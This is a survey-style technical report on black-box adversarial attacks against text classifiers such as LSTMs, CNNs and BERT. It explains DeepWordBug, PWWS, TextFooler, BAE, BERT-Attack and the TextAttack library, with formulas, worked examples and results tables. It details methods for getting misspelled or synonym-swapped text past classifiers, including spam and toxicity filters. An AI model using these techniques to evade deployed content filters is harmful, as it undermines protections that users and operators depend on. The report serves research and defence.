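# Black-box adversarial attacks on text classifiers: DeepWordBug, PWWS, TextFooler and TextAttack

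## Attacking a classifier through its scores: the setting and DeepWordBug's misspellings

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter labels email as spam or non-spam, a sentiment classifier labels reviews as positive or negative, and a topic classifier labels news items by subject, such as sport or business. An adversarial example is an altered input that the classifier labels wrongly, even though the alteration should not have changed the correct label. For example, a classifier might mark a favourable film review as negative after someone misspells two of its words. Spammers have long made such alterations by hand. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) point out in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* that spammers misspell words to get past filters while keeping the message readable. Since the late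 2010s, researchers have written programs that find such alterations automatically. DeepWordBug, PWWS, TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack are among the best known, and all five rely only on the classifier's outputs.

Researchers mostly tested these programs on three kinds of neural network, all of which first split a text into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters). An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the tokens in order and updates a memory at each one. A CNN (convolutional neural network) slides small filters along the text to detect short patterns wherever they occur. BERT, which Google released in 2018, relates every token to every other and is already trained on a large body of text, so users only need to adjust it to their own labels.

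### Why the methods for images do not carry over

The study of adversarial examples in deep networks began with images. There the attacker takes an image x, adds a small change Δx, and looks for an altered image x′ such that

x′ = x + Δx,  ‖Δx‖ₚ < ε,  F(x′) ≠ F(x)

where F is the classifier, ‖Δx‖ₚ is a measure of the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which a tiny change to each pixel most increases the model's error, and then take a step that way.

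Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, where they name two obstacles to perturbing text as one would an image. Text is symbolic, so a small change Δx has no obvious meaning; there is no way to move "good" slightly towards "bad" as one can brighten a pixel slightly. The norms that measure changes in pixel values also do not measure how far apart two texts are. An attacker can get around the first obstacle by using word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a model. The attacker shifts a word's vector along the gradient, then picks the word whose vector is nearest to the result. But that word may be unrelated to the original, and the method needs the gradient, which an outsider does not have.

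### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the outputs. Each submitted text is a query, and an attack that needs fewer queries is more efficient. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted attacks on image models by the information they require, and researchers on text use much the same scheme. A score-based attack uses the model's probability for each label. A hard-label attack, which Brendel and colleagues call decision-based, uses only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, uses full access to it to find adversarial examples, and submits them to the target. This relies on the observation that an example that fools one model often fools another.

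Access to probabilities makes the search far easier. If changing one word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.70, the attacker learns that the word matters, even though the label stays the same. An attacker who sees only labels learns little from most small changes, because they leave the label unchanged. Hard-label attacks on text therefore tend to replace words at random until the label flips, then work back towards the original text.

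DeepWordBug, PWWS and TextFooler are all score-based, which limits how far their results apply to deployed systems. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, observe that most real-world interfaces do not return confidence scores. They add that queries cost money and that sending many nearly identical texts may expose the attacker. Gao and colleagues' main example of a realistic target is Perspective, a Google service that rates how toxic a comment is and that anyone can query over the web.

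### The parts of an attack and the measures of success

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software framework for running such attacks, describes every attack as a combination of four parts. The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded, which means producing any wrong label in an untargeted attack or one particular wrong label in a targeted attack. The transformation generates possible replacements for a word, such as misspellings or synonyms. Constraints are tests that an altered text must pass, such as a maximum number of changed letters or a minimum similarity to the original. The search method determines which of the possible changes to try and in what order.

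The division is useful because many attacks differ in only one part, as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) found in their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*. The most common search method they found is importance ranking, which orders a text's words by how much the model's score changes when each is removed or masked, then alters words from the top of the list down. DeepWordBug works this way, and PWWS and TextFooler later kept the ranking but replaced words with synonyms.

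Two percentages describe the outcome. After-attack accuracy is the share of test texts that the model still labels correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds an altered version that changes the model's label. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly, and an attack on those 900 changes the labels of 600. The success rate is 67%, and accuracy falls from 90% to 30%, which is a drop of 60 percentage points, or 67% in relative terms.

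Neither figure means much unless the altered texts are fair tests. An altered text is label-preserving if people give it the same label as the original. It is meaning-preserving if people judge that it means the same thing as the original. This is a stricter requirement, because an altered review can still be favourable but praise something else.

### How DeepWordBug chooses and misspells words

DeepWordBug scores the tokens for importance, then makes small spelling changes in the highest-ranked ones. Gao and colleagues propose four scores. Let the text be the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let F now stand for the probability that the model assigns to its original label.

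The replace-1 score compares the full text with a copy in which one token has become xᵢ′, the "unknown" token that a model uses for any word outside its dictionary:

R1S(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, xᵢ′, …, xₙ)

The temporal head score suits models that process a text in order. It measures how much the prediction moves when the i-th token arrives:

THS(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ) − F(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

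This ignores everything that comes after the token. The temporal tail score takes the opposite view and compares the end of the text with and without the token in front of it:

TTS(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ)

The combined score adds the two, with a weight λ that the attacker sets:

CS(xᵢ) = THS(xᵢ) + λ · TTS(xᵢ)

None of these needs a gradient. The attacker submits shortened or altered copies of the text and subtracts one probability from another, so the number of queries grows only linearly with the text's length.

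The second step uses four kinds of edit. A swap exchanges two neighbouring letters ("Team" becomes "Taem"), a substitution replaces a letter with a random one ("Texm"), a deletion drops a letter ("Tem") and an insertion adds one ("Tezam"). The attack limits the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. A swap adds 2 to this distance and each of the other edits adds 1. The algorithm works down the ranking and misspells one token after another until it reaches the limit. As published, it does not stop when the label flips.

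Gao and colleagues draw their illustration from the sentence "this film has a special place in my heart". In this example, where all the scores are invented, a sentiment classifier gives that sentence a probability of 0.95 for "positive". Replacing "heart" with the unknown token lowers the probability to 0.60, so the replace-1 score of "heart" is 0.35. The sentence without "heart" scores 0.80, so the word's head score is 0.15. The word "heart" alone scores 0.75 and an empty text scores 0.50, so its tail score is 0.25.

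| Word | Replace-1 | Head | Tail | Combined (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| special | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| heart | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The replace-1, tail and combined scores all rank "heart" first, though the head score would rank "special" above it. A swap turns "heart" into "herat", an edit distance of 2. If "herat" is not in the dictionary, the model receives the same input as in the replace-1 query, and the probability is again 0.60. The label is still "positive", so the attack goes on to "special", which becomes "spceial". If the probability now falls to 0.35, the label flips, with a total edit distance of 4.

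The attack works because a word-level model looks each word up in a dictionary of fixed size and gives every missing string the same "unknown" vector, however closely it resembles a known word. A person recognizes the typing error and reads on, though Gao and colleagues cite a psychological study in which swapped letters slowed readers by about 11%. They also estimate that a misspelling will rarely produce another real word, because seven letters allow about 8 billion combinations and a dictionary seldom holds more than 50,000 words. The risk is higher than that ratio suggests, because real misspellings stay close to real words. For example, "Herat" is a city in Afghanistan and might well be in the dictionary of a model trained on news.

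### Results on eight datasets

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on eight datasets: news topics (AG's News), Amazon and Yelp reviews in two versions each, encyclopedia categories (DBPedia), questions from Yahoo! Answers, and the Enron collection of spam and ordinary email. They attacked a bidirectional LSTM with words as tokens (Word-LSTM) and a CNN with characters as tokens (Char-CNN), and limited the changes to an edit distance of 30 per text. For comparison, they applied the same edits to tokens chosen at random and to tokens chosen by gradient, which requires full access to the model.

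Average fall in accuracy, relative to accuracy before the attack:

| Way of choosing tokens | Word-LSTM | Char-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7% | 11% |
| Gradient (white-box) | 16% | 22% |
| Replace-1 | 63% | 49% |
| Temporal head | 44% | 11% |
| Temporal tail | 68% | 32% |
| Combined | 64% | 30% |

The paper's headline figures, 68% for the Word-LSTM and 48% for the Char-CNN (48.58% before rounding), are the best entry in each column. Both are relative falls in accuracy rather than percentage points. On AG's News, for example, the tail score cut the Word-LSTM's accuracy from 90.5% to 21.3%, a fall of 69 points, or 76% in relative terms. The most effective score differs between the models, so an attacker who did not know the type of model and chose the tail score would have cut the Char-CNN's accuracy by only about a third.

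It is odd at first sight that a black-box ranking should beat one based on gradients. Gao and colleagues suggest that the gradient is a poor measure of a token's importance, and the mechanism bears them out: a gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, whereas replacing a word with "unknown" is a large one, and the replace-1 score measures that very replacement. (One entry in the gradient column for AG's News contradicts itself, and the Word-LSTM average would be about 21% if the accuracy printed there is right. The order of the methods would not change.)

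The size of the budget is a more serious problem. Against the Word-LSTM, each substitution misspells one word, so a budget of 30 allows up to 30 misspelled words. That is 16% of an average Enron email (190 words) and nearly three quarters of an average AG's News item (about 41 words). Yet the random baseline lowered accuracy on AG's News by only about one point, which is surprisingly little if most of the words had really become unknown. The paper includes no test with readers, only the opinion that most people would understand the altered texts. One of its printed examples, from an email about a gas system and the Carthage curve, contains the phrase "gsa ststem tp hte caethage curve", which a reader might not be able to decipher without the original. Pruthi and colleagues did test readers, on much lighter attacks of their own, and found that 48 of 50 altered reviews kept their sentiment,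 compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

The type of edit made little difference, except for swaps, which use up the edit budget twice as fast. Varying the dictionary size from 5,000 to 20,000 words also made little difference. Both findings fit the explanation that the damage comes from the unknown token. The token can also favour one label. In the Enron data, 70% of its occurrences were in spam, so turning words into unknown tokens pushed a message towards the spam label. The attack was therefore better at making legitimate email look like spam than at getting spam through, although spammers want the latter.

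Gao and colleagues also tested whether the altered texts transfer between models. They generated the texts against one LSTM and ran them on others that differed in reading direction or word embeddings. Accuracy on those models dropped from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. All of the models were word-level LSTMs doing the same task, so a misspelling that became "unknown" for one would usually become "unknown" for the others. The experiment does not show that the texts would fool a different kind of model.

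### Correcting the spelling, or training on the misspellings

The obvious defense against these misspellings is to run a spelling corrector before the classifier. Gao and colleagues tested this by putting a standard Python autocorrection package in front of an LSTM that labelled 88.45% of unaltered texts correctly.

| Edit in each chosen word | Accuracy under attack | With autocorrection |
|---|---|---|
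| One insertion | 12.3% | 82.1% |
| One swap | 14.8% | 77.3% |
| One substitution | 12.3% | 74.9% |
| One deletion | 14.1% | 62.4% |
| Two substitutions | 11.9% | 54.5% |
| Two deletions | 14.3% | 33.7% |

The corrector undoes nearly all the damage from single insertions but little of the damage from double deletions, where 34% accuracy is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four labels. Two missing letters also make a word harder for people to read ("Team" might become "Tm"), so the edits that best survive correction are also the ones for which it is most important to check that the text keeps its label. Gao and colleagues also object that autocorrection is slow on large volumes of text.

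They then tried adversarial training, which means training the model further on altered texts with their correct labels. Ten passes through 20,000 altered texts and their originals raised accuracy on altered texts from about 12% to 62%, while accuracy on normal texts fell slightly. Adversarial training helped much less when Pruthi and colleagues searched for the most damaging single-letter edit in each sentence. That attack cut the accuracy of their BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%, and adversarial training raised it only to 47.0%, because the training did not generalise to misspellings of new words. An off-the-shelf spelling corrector raised accuracy to 67.0%, and their own defence, a network trained to recognise corrupted words from their letters and context, raised it to 75.0%.

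### Models that split words into pieces

BERT's tokeniser, WordPiece, splits a word that is missing from its vocabulary into shorter pieces that are present, so most misspelled words do not become "unknown". Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, give the example of "natuee", a mistyped "nature", which WordPiece splits into "nat", "ue" and "e". The model receives fragments with meanings of their own, and their vectors do not add up to anything like "nature". Random typing errors that replaced 5% of characters with their neighbours on the keyboard lowered BERT's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) on film reviews from 0.93 to 0.79.

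Pruthi and colleagues found that using word pieces made a model more vulnerable when an attacker chose the edits, even though part of a misspelled word often survives. Under their single-letter attack, a word-level LSTM's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6%, a much smaller drop than BERT's. Almost every misspelling of "beautiful" gives a word-level model the same input, so the attacker has little more than one option per word. For a model that works with word pieces or characters, each misspelling is a different input, and the attacker can keep trying them until one works. For the same reason, among their defences, a word recogniser that returned the neutral word "a" whenever it was unsure protected BERT better than the most accurate recogniser, because it left the attacker fewer distinct inputs to produce.

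DeepWordBug makes little use of this freedom, since it picks its letters at random instead of searching for the most damaging misspelling. When Morris and colleagues ran their own version on AG's News, it succeeded on 83.4% of texts against an LSTM, changing 19% of the words, and on 60.7% against BERT, changing 25%. These shares of changed words are far below what a fixed budget of 30 edits implies for texts of that length, and the results are better evidence for the attack than the original experiment. Newer language models still usually split words into pieces, and they still have this weakness. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "asssembly", where one extra letter turns a single familiar token into "ass" and "sembly", and the token "sembly" rarely appears in training.

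## Replacing words with supposed synonyms: PWWS, TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack

A spelling corrector can undo much of the damage that DeepWordBug does, but it can't catch PWWS, TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack, because they replace one dictionary word with another. Like DeepWordBug, these attacks are score-based and rank words by importance. They differ mainly in where they get the replacement words. PWWS uses a thesaurus, TextFooler takes the nearest neighbours of a word's vector, and BAE and BERT-Attack use a language model's predictions.

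### Synonyms from a thesaurus: PWWS

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, introduced PWWS, whose name abbreviates the last four words of that title. It draws on WordNet, a large database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. The attack puts each synonym of a word into the text in turn and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. Write P(y | x) for the probability that the model gives the correct label y on the text x, and xᵢ* for the text with the best synonym in place of the i-th word. The best probability drop for that word is

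ΔPᵢ* = P(y | x) − P(y | xᵢ*)

PWWS also measures each word's saliency Sᵢ, which is simply DeepWordBug's replace-1 score under another name. A softmax function turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1, and the product of weight and probability drop gives the score that decides the order of replacement:

Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ · ΔPᵢ*,  where softmax(S)ᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

The attack makes the chosen replacements in descending order of H and stops as soon as the label changes. It computes every score once, on the original text, so the order does not change when one replacement makes another word more or less important.

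As an example with invented numbers, suppose a sentiment classifier gives the text "truly great film" a probability of 0.95 for "positive".

| Word | Probability with word unknown | Saliency | Softmax weight | Best synonym | Probability with synonym | Drop | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truly | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.290 | really | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| great | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.433 | big | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.087 |
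| film | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.276 | flick | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.111 |

PWWS replaces "film" first, although "great" has ten times its saliency. If "truly great flick" scores 0.55, the label is still "positive", so the attack replaces "great" next. If "truly big flick" scores 0.35, the label flips and the attack ends after two replacements.

The softmax flattens the saliencies so much that the probability drop often decides the order. Each saliency in a text is the same starting probability minus another probability, so two of them can differ by at most 1, and the larger softmax weight can be at most e (about 2.7) times the smaller. The probability drops have no such limit on their ratio. For example, a drop of 0.40 is four times a drop of 0.10, so it ranks higher whatever the saliencies are.

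In Ren and colleagues' tests, PWWS worked best on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews. It cut the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM from 84.86% to 2.00% while replacing only 3.38% of the words, or about 11 words in an average review. It was much weaker on AG's News, where accuracy fell from 89.70% to 56.30% for a character-level CNN and from 90.56% to 56.72% for a word-level one, with 17% to 19% of the words replaced. Ren and colleagues observe that the attack works less well when there are more than two labels. Length probably matters too, since a short news item has fewer words to replace.

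Their comparisons also show how much the ordering formula contributes. Against the LSTM on IMDB, substituting the best synonyms from left to right lowered accuracy to 3.57% and replaced 4.34% of the words, nearly as good as PWWS. Choosing synonyms at random lowered accuracy only to 37.79%. The order mattered more against a CNN on the same reviews, where the left-to-right method replaced 15% of the words and PWWS replaced under 4%.

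### Mixed senses and swapped numbers

A word's synonyms in WordNet depend on its sense, but PWWS pools the synonyms of all senses. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a review containing "I highly recommend it". In this sense, the only synonym of "recommend" is "commend", but the pool also contains "urge" and "advocate", which belong to the sense of pushing for something. Chiang and Lee used a program to identify the sense of each original word in 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in news items. About 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense and 75% were synonyms in some other sense. Such programs make mistakes, particularly where WordNet draws fine distinctions, but those mistakes are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. In one example from Ren and colleagues, PWWS replaces "great" with "big"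 in "This is a great show", and that change alone flips the label to negative.

PWWS adds one more candidate replacement for each named entity, such as a person, place or organisation. This candidate is the entity of the same type that is most frequent in texts with a different label. The program that finds the entities also includes numbers, and the most frequent number in positive film reviews was 7. In one printed example, PWWS changes the rating in "gave this movie 1/10" to 7, and the classifier's label flips from negative to positive. Ren and colleagues present this as a success with only one replacement. A reader might still label the review negative because the rest of it is hostile, but 7 is not a synonym of 1/10, and a rating of 7 is real evidence for a positive label. Counting the entities also requires a collection of labelled texts, which most black-box attacks do not need.

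### Neighbours among word vectors: TextFooler

Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of synonyms. A model learns them from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites occur in much the same contexts. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in a widely used set of vectors. Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts existing vectors with the help of lists of synonyms and antonyms. Take the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos, where cos is the cosine similarity of their vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). The procedure then minimises the sum of

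- max(0, 1 − d) over all pairs of antonyms, which pushes antonyms apart until they are at right angles;
- d over all pairs of synonyms, which pulls synonyms together;
- max(0, d − d₀) over all pairs of words that were neighbours originally, where d₀ is their old distance, which keeps the rest of the space roughly as it was.

After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms were gone, but "afford" is not a synonym, and the new neighbours of "British" included "London" and "BBC". Each word still has only one vector, even if its sense varies between sentences.

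TextFooler takes its candidates from these vectors. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe an attack that starts by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion flips the label, the score also includes the rise in the probability of the new label. With two labels, this doubles the score. If deleting "great" lowers "positive" from 0.90 to 0.40, "negative" rises from 0.10 to 0.60, and the score is 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00. The attack leaves out stop words such as "the" and "none", then works down the ranking and does the following for each word:

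1. It finds up to 50 words whose counter-fitted vectors are nearest to that of the original word and exceed a minimum similarity.
2. It keeps those that have the same part of speech.
3. It puts each one into the text and keeps those for which the new text is similar enough to the old one. The measure is the cosine similarity of two vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole passage into a single vector.
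4. It queries the target model with each remaining text. If any of them flips the label, the attack picks the one most similar to the original and ends. Otherwise it makes the replacement that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and moves on to the next word.

Unlike PWWS, TextFooler queries candidates only for the words it reaches, and it tests them in the text as already altered. Jin and colleagues report these results against BERT, on 1,000 texts from each dataset. (MR consists of single sentences from film reviews.)

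| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake News | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

On MR, this amounts to about three changed words per sentence. On the fake-news data, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article as real, which is what a publisher of false stories would want.

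TextFooler depends heavily on its word ranking. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random but changed the same share of them, after-attack accuracy was 68.3% instead of 11.5% on MR, and 80.8% instead of 12.5% on AG's News. The order of replacement had seemed much less important in the test of PWWS against an LSTM, but there each method could keep replacing words until the label flipped. A good ranking mainly reduces the number of words an attack has to change.

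### How strict TextFooler's filters are

The paper gives 0.7 as the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement, but the released code seems to use 0.5. A comment in TextAttack's version of the attack notes the discrepancy, and *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) also gives the threshold as 0.5. The lower threshold allows replacements less similar to the original word, so the published results may come from a looser rule than the one in the paper.

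An error in the sentence check has the opposite effect, making the check much stricter than its nominal setting. According to TextAttack, the program was meant to divide the angle between two sentence vectors by π, subtract the result from 1, and require a similarity of at least 0.5, which would allow angles up to 90 degrees (a cosine of at least 0). The released program leaves out the division, so it allows angles only up to half a radian, or about 29 degrees (a cosine of at least 0.88).

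The check is still a limited safeguard. It covers only a 15-word window around the change and compares each new text with the previous altered version instead of the original, so a text can drift a long way in small steps. Removing the check made the attack only slightly stronger, with after-attack accuracy on MR falling from 11.5% to 6.2%. In one sentence, which likened a film to "a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler changed "place" to "spot" with the check and to "mise" without it. "Spot" is the better synonym, but both changes lose the comparison because *Melrose Place* is a television series.

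Jin and colleagues list further errors made by TextFooler. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because "testify" is close to "show" in the sense of proving something. The part-of-speech filter also allowed "motorcycle" to replace "biking", producing "A man with headphones is motorcycle", because "biking" can be a noun or a verb.

### Predictions from a masked language model: BAE and BERT-Attack

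BERT is pretrained as a masked language model, which means it learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. An attacker can therefore use the original BERT, without adapting it to a classification task, to propose replacements that suit a particular sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor". A synonym for "poor" chosen without context might be "broke", whereas a masked language model can propose "terrible".

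BAE ranks words by deletion, as TextFooler does. It then replaces the chosen word with BERT's mask symbol and takes the model's 50 most probable words for that position. It can also keep the original word and insert a mask symbol to its left or right, which it fills in the same way. BAE discards stop words and any text whose sentence-encoder similarity to the original is below 0.8. For replacements, it also discards words with a different part of speech, and in sentiment tasks it filters out antonyms using counter-fitted vectors. It makes the final choice by the same rule as TextFooler.

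Garg and Ramakrishnan tested four versions against a BERT classifier on MR:

| Attack | After-attack accuracy | Average sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | – |
| TextFooler | 30.7% | 0.90 |
| BAE, replacement only | 44.1% | 0.87 |
| BAE, insertion only | 32.1% | 0.96 |
| BAE, replacement or insertion | 20.3% | 0.94 |
| BAE, replacement then insertion | 19.2% | 0.92 |

Here BAE beats TextFooler only when it can both replace and insert words. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BERT's predictions disturb a BERT classifier less because the predicting model and the classifier started from the same parameters. Their TextFooler result on MR is also much weaker than the 11.5% that Jin and colleagues report, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable. The IMDB results are not comparable either, because the BAE paper's version of the dataset has only 100 test texts, averaging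 about 18 words.

Insertion scores highest on similarity because it keeps every original word, but that is weak evidence that it preserves the meaning, since putting "hardly" before "good" would also keep every word. One of the paper's examples, "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", is oddly worded but still favourable, and the classifier labelled it negative. The similarity check was also weaker than the threshold of 0.8 implies. TextAttack quotes correspondence in which the attack's creators say that for texts shorter than 15 words they lowered the threshold to 0.1, which accepts nearly everything. The average text is shorter than 15 words in four of the paper's seven datasets.

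BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives BERT the whole sentence without masking the word to be replaced. Li and colleagues argue that if "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", the remaining words fit "dog" as well as "cat". If the word stays visible, BERT's predictions for its position should be closer to it in meaning. This also takes less computation, because one pass through BERT produces candidates for every position, whereas BAE needs a new pass for each masked word.

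Chiang and Lee later swapped the two descriptions, saying that BERT-Attack masks the word and BAE leaves it visible. Both original papers contradict this, as does the code in TextAttack's *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM*. The mix-up may have arisen because BERT-Attack does use the mask symbol, but only to rank words by importance, masking each word in turn and measuring the effect on the target model's score.

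When BERT splits a word into several pieces, BERT-Attack combines the candidates for each piece and keeps the combinations to which BERT assigns the highest probability. With 48 candidates per piece, a three-piece word has 110,592 combinations. TextAttack includes a warning that its version of the attack is very slow, but Li and colleagues measured 16 seconds per IMDB review for their own program, compared with 42 for TextFooler.

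BERT-Attack has fewer filters than BAE. It removes stop words and, in sentiment tasks, antonyms, but it does not check the part of speech. Its creators told the developers of TextAttack that they applied the sentence-encoder test only after generating all the altered texts, with a minimum score of 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like IMDB. The test therefore removes some altered texts but does not guide the search.

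BERT-Attack cut the accuracy of BERT classifiers on IMDB from 90.9% to 11.4%, changing 4.4% of the words and using 454 queries per review. On AG's News it cut accuracy from 94.2% to 10.6%, changing 15.4% of the words and using 213 queries. TextFooler needed more than twice as many queries on IMDB, partly because it queries all the candidates for a word so that it can pick the most similar, whereas BERT-Attack stops at the first one that flips the label.

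### A word can fit the sentence and reverse its meaning

A masked language model may well propose "bad" as a replacement for "good", because it learns which words are likely in a context, and "The food was good" and "The food was bad" are equally natural English. Garg and Ramakrishnan use this example to explain why BAE needs filters. Ordinary word vectors also place "expensive" next to "inexpensive", because the two words appear in similar contexts. A part-of-speech filter does not remove these antonyms, since they are adjectives like the words they replace. Leaving the original word visible gives the model more information about it, but does not require the replacement to mean the same. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their candidates are sometimes antonyms or irrelevant words.

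Chiang and Lee counted how many real synonyms each source provides. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG's News, collected 30 candidates for each from three sources, and compared them with WordNet. The table gives the average number of each kind.

| Source of candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other senses | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
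| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, intact sentence | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The intact sentence produces more synonyms than the masked one, as Li and colleagues expected, but still fewer than one among 30 candidates. It also produces slightly more antonyms. These lists are unfiltered, and WordNet leaves out many acceptable paraphrases. Even so, the attacks depend heavily on their filters to find the few suitable words.

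An antonym filter removes only some of the replacements that change a sentence's meaning. It can stop "bad" from replacing "good", but not "average", which isn't an antonym of "good" but still turns praise into indifference. In one of BERT-Attack's published examples, "I highly recommend it" becomes "I inordinately recommend it", which suggests that the recommendation is excessive. BAE and BERT-Attack also use the filter only for sentiment tasks, so in a news item "profits rose" could become "profits fell". The change would reverse the meaning, but the correct label would still be "business".

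## TextAttack: comparing attacks, testing defences and newer targets

The results so far come from separate experiments with different models, test texts and filters, so they do not show which attack is strongest. Morris and colleagues released TextAttack in 2020 partly to allow such comparisons. This open-source Python library includes 16 published attacks, rebuilt as "recipes" from interchangeable goal functions, transformations, constraints and search methods.

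### Attacks as recipes

The recipes for the five attacks in this report all use importance ranking as their search method, and all leave stop words unchanged. They differ in the other parts:

| Recipe | Transformation | Further constraints |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Insert, delete, swap or substitute a letter | Maximum edit distance |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | None on similarity |
| TextFooler | Neighbours among counter-fitted vectors | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity |
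| BAE | BERT's predictions for a masked word | Sentence similarity |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions, including combined word pieces | Sentence similarity, maximum number of changed words |

The PWWS recipe is only a few lines of code. Its goal is any wrong label, its transformation is a swap for a WordNet synonym, and its search method is the PWWS word ranking. Two constraints prevent the attack from changing a stop word or changing the same word twice. The recipe leaves out the named-entity swaps because, according to a comment in the code, they require labelled data, so it is not quite the attack that Ren and colleagues tested. Results reported for "PWWS" from TextAttack therefore do not include changes like the one from 1/10 to 7. The BAE recipe is also narrower than the original, because it only replaces words, while the strongest versions of BAE also insert them.

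Users can replace one part of an attack and keep the rest. For example, Morris and colleagues put a French WordNet into the PWWS recipe and used it on CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT. The library works with any model if the user wraps it in a function that takes a list of texts and returns predictions. It also stores the model's outputs, which saves time because some searches query the same text repeatedly. In one test, 736 of a genetic algorithm's 1,029 queries per text were repeats that the library could answer from its stored outputs.

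The 2020 release included 82 trained models, along with tools for adversarial training and for adding altered texts to small training sets. Researchers still use the library. Guo and colleagues took their BERT, LSTM and CNN targets from it for a paper published in 2026.

### The same model, the same constraints

In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser and colleagues used TextAttack to run the same four attacks on two BERT classifiers, one trained on AG's News and one on Yelp reviews, with 1,000 test texts from each dataset. They then repeated the test, also requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the counter-fitted vectors of each word and its replacement. TextFooler already has this constraint, so its results stayed the same.

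| Attack | AG's News | Yelp | AG's News, extra constraint | Yelp, extra constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 20.7% | 49.5% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% | 16.4% | 33.3% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

These success rates depend heavily on how much each attack is allowed to change the text. BAE and BERT-Attack both take their candidates from BERT, but BAE requires a sentence similarity of 0.936 and BERT-Attack only 0.2. The extra constraint favours TextFooler because TextFooler draws its candidates from the same vectors that the constraint measures.

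TextFooler also benefits from its lenient sentence-similarity check. Hauser and colleagues kept the threshold and search method but made the check compare each altered text with the original instead of the previous version. TextFooler's success rate then fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used the library to compare TextFooler's search with that of an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts, changes words in them at random and combines the most successful. TextFooler had higher reported success rates than the genetic attack, but it also had looser constraints. When both used TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts against a BERT classifier on MR, and TextFooler's greedy search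 on 91.1%. TextFooler's reported advantage had therefore come from its constraints. Its search needed far fewer queries, though, with 77 per text compared with about 3,226.

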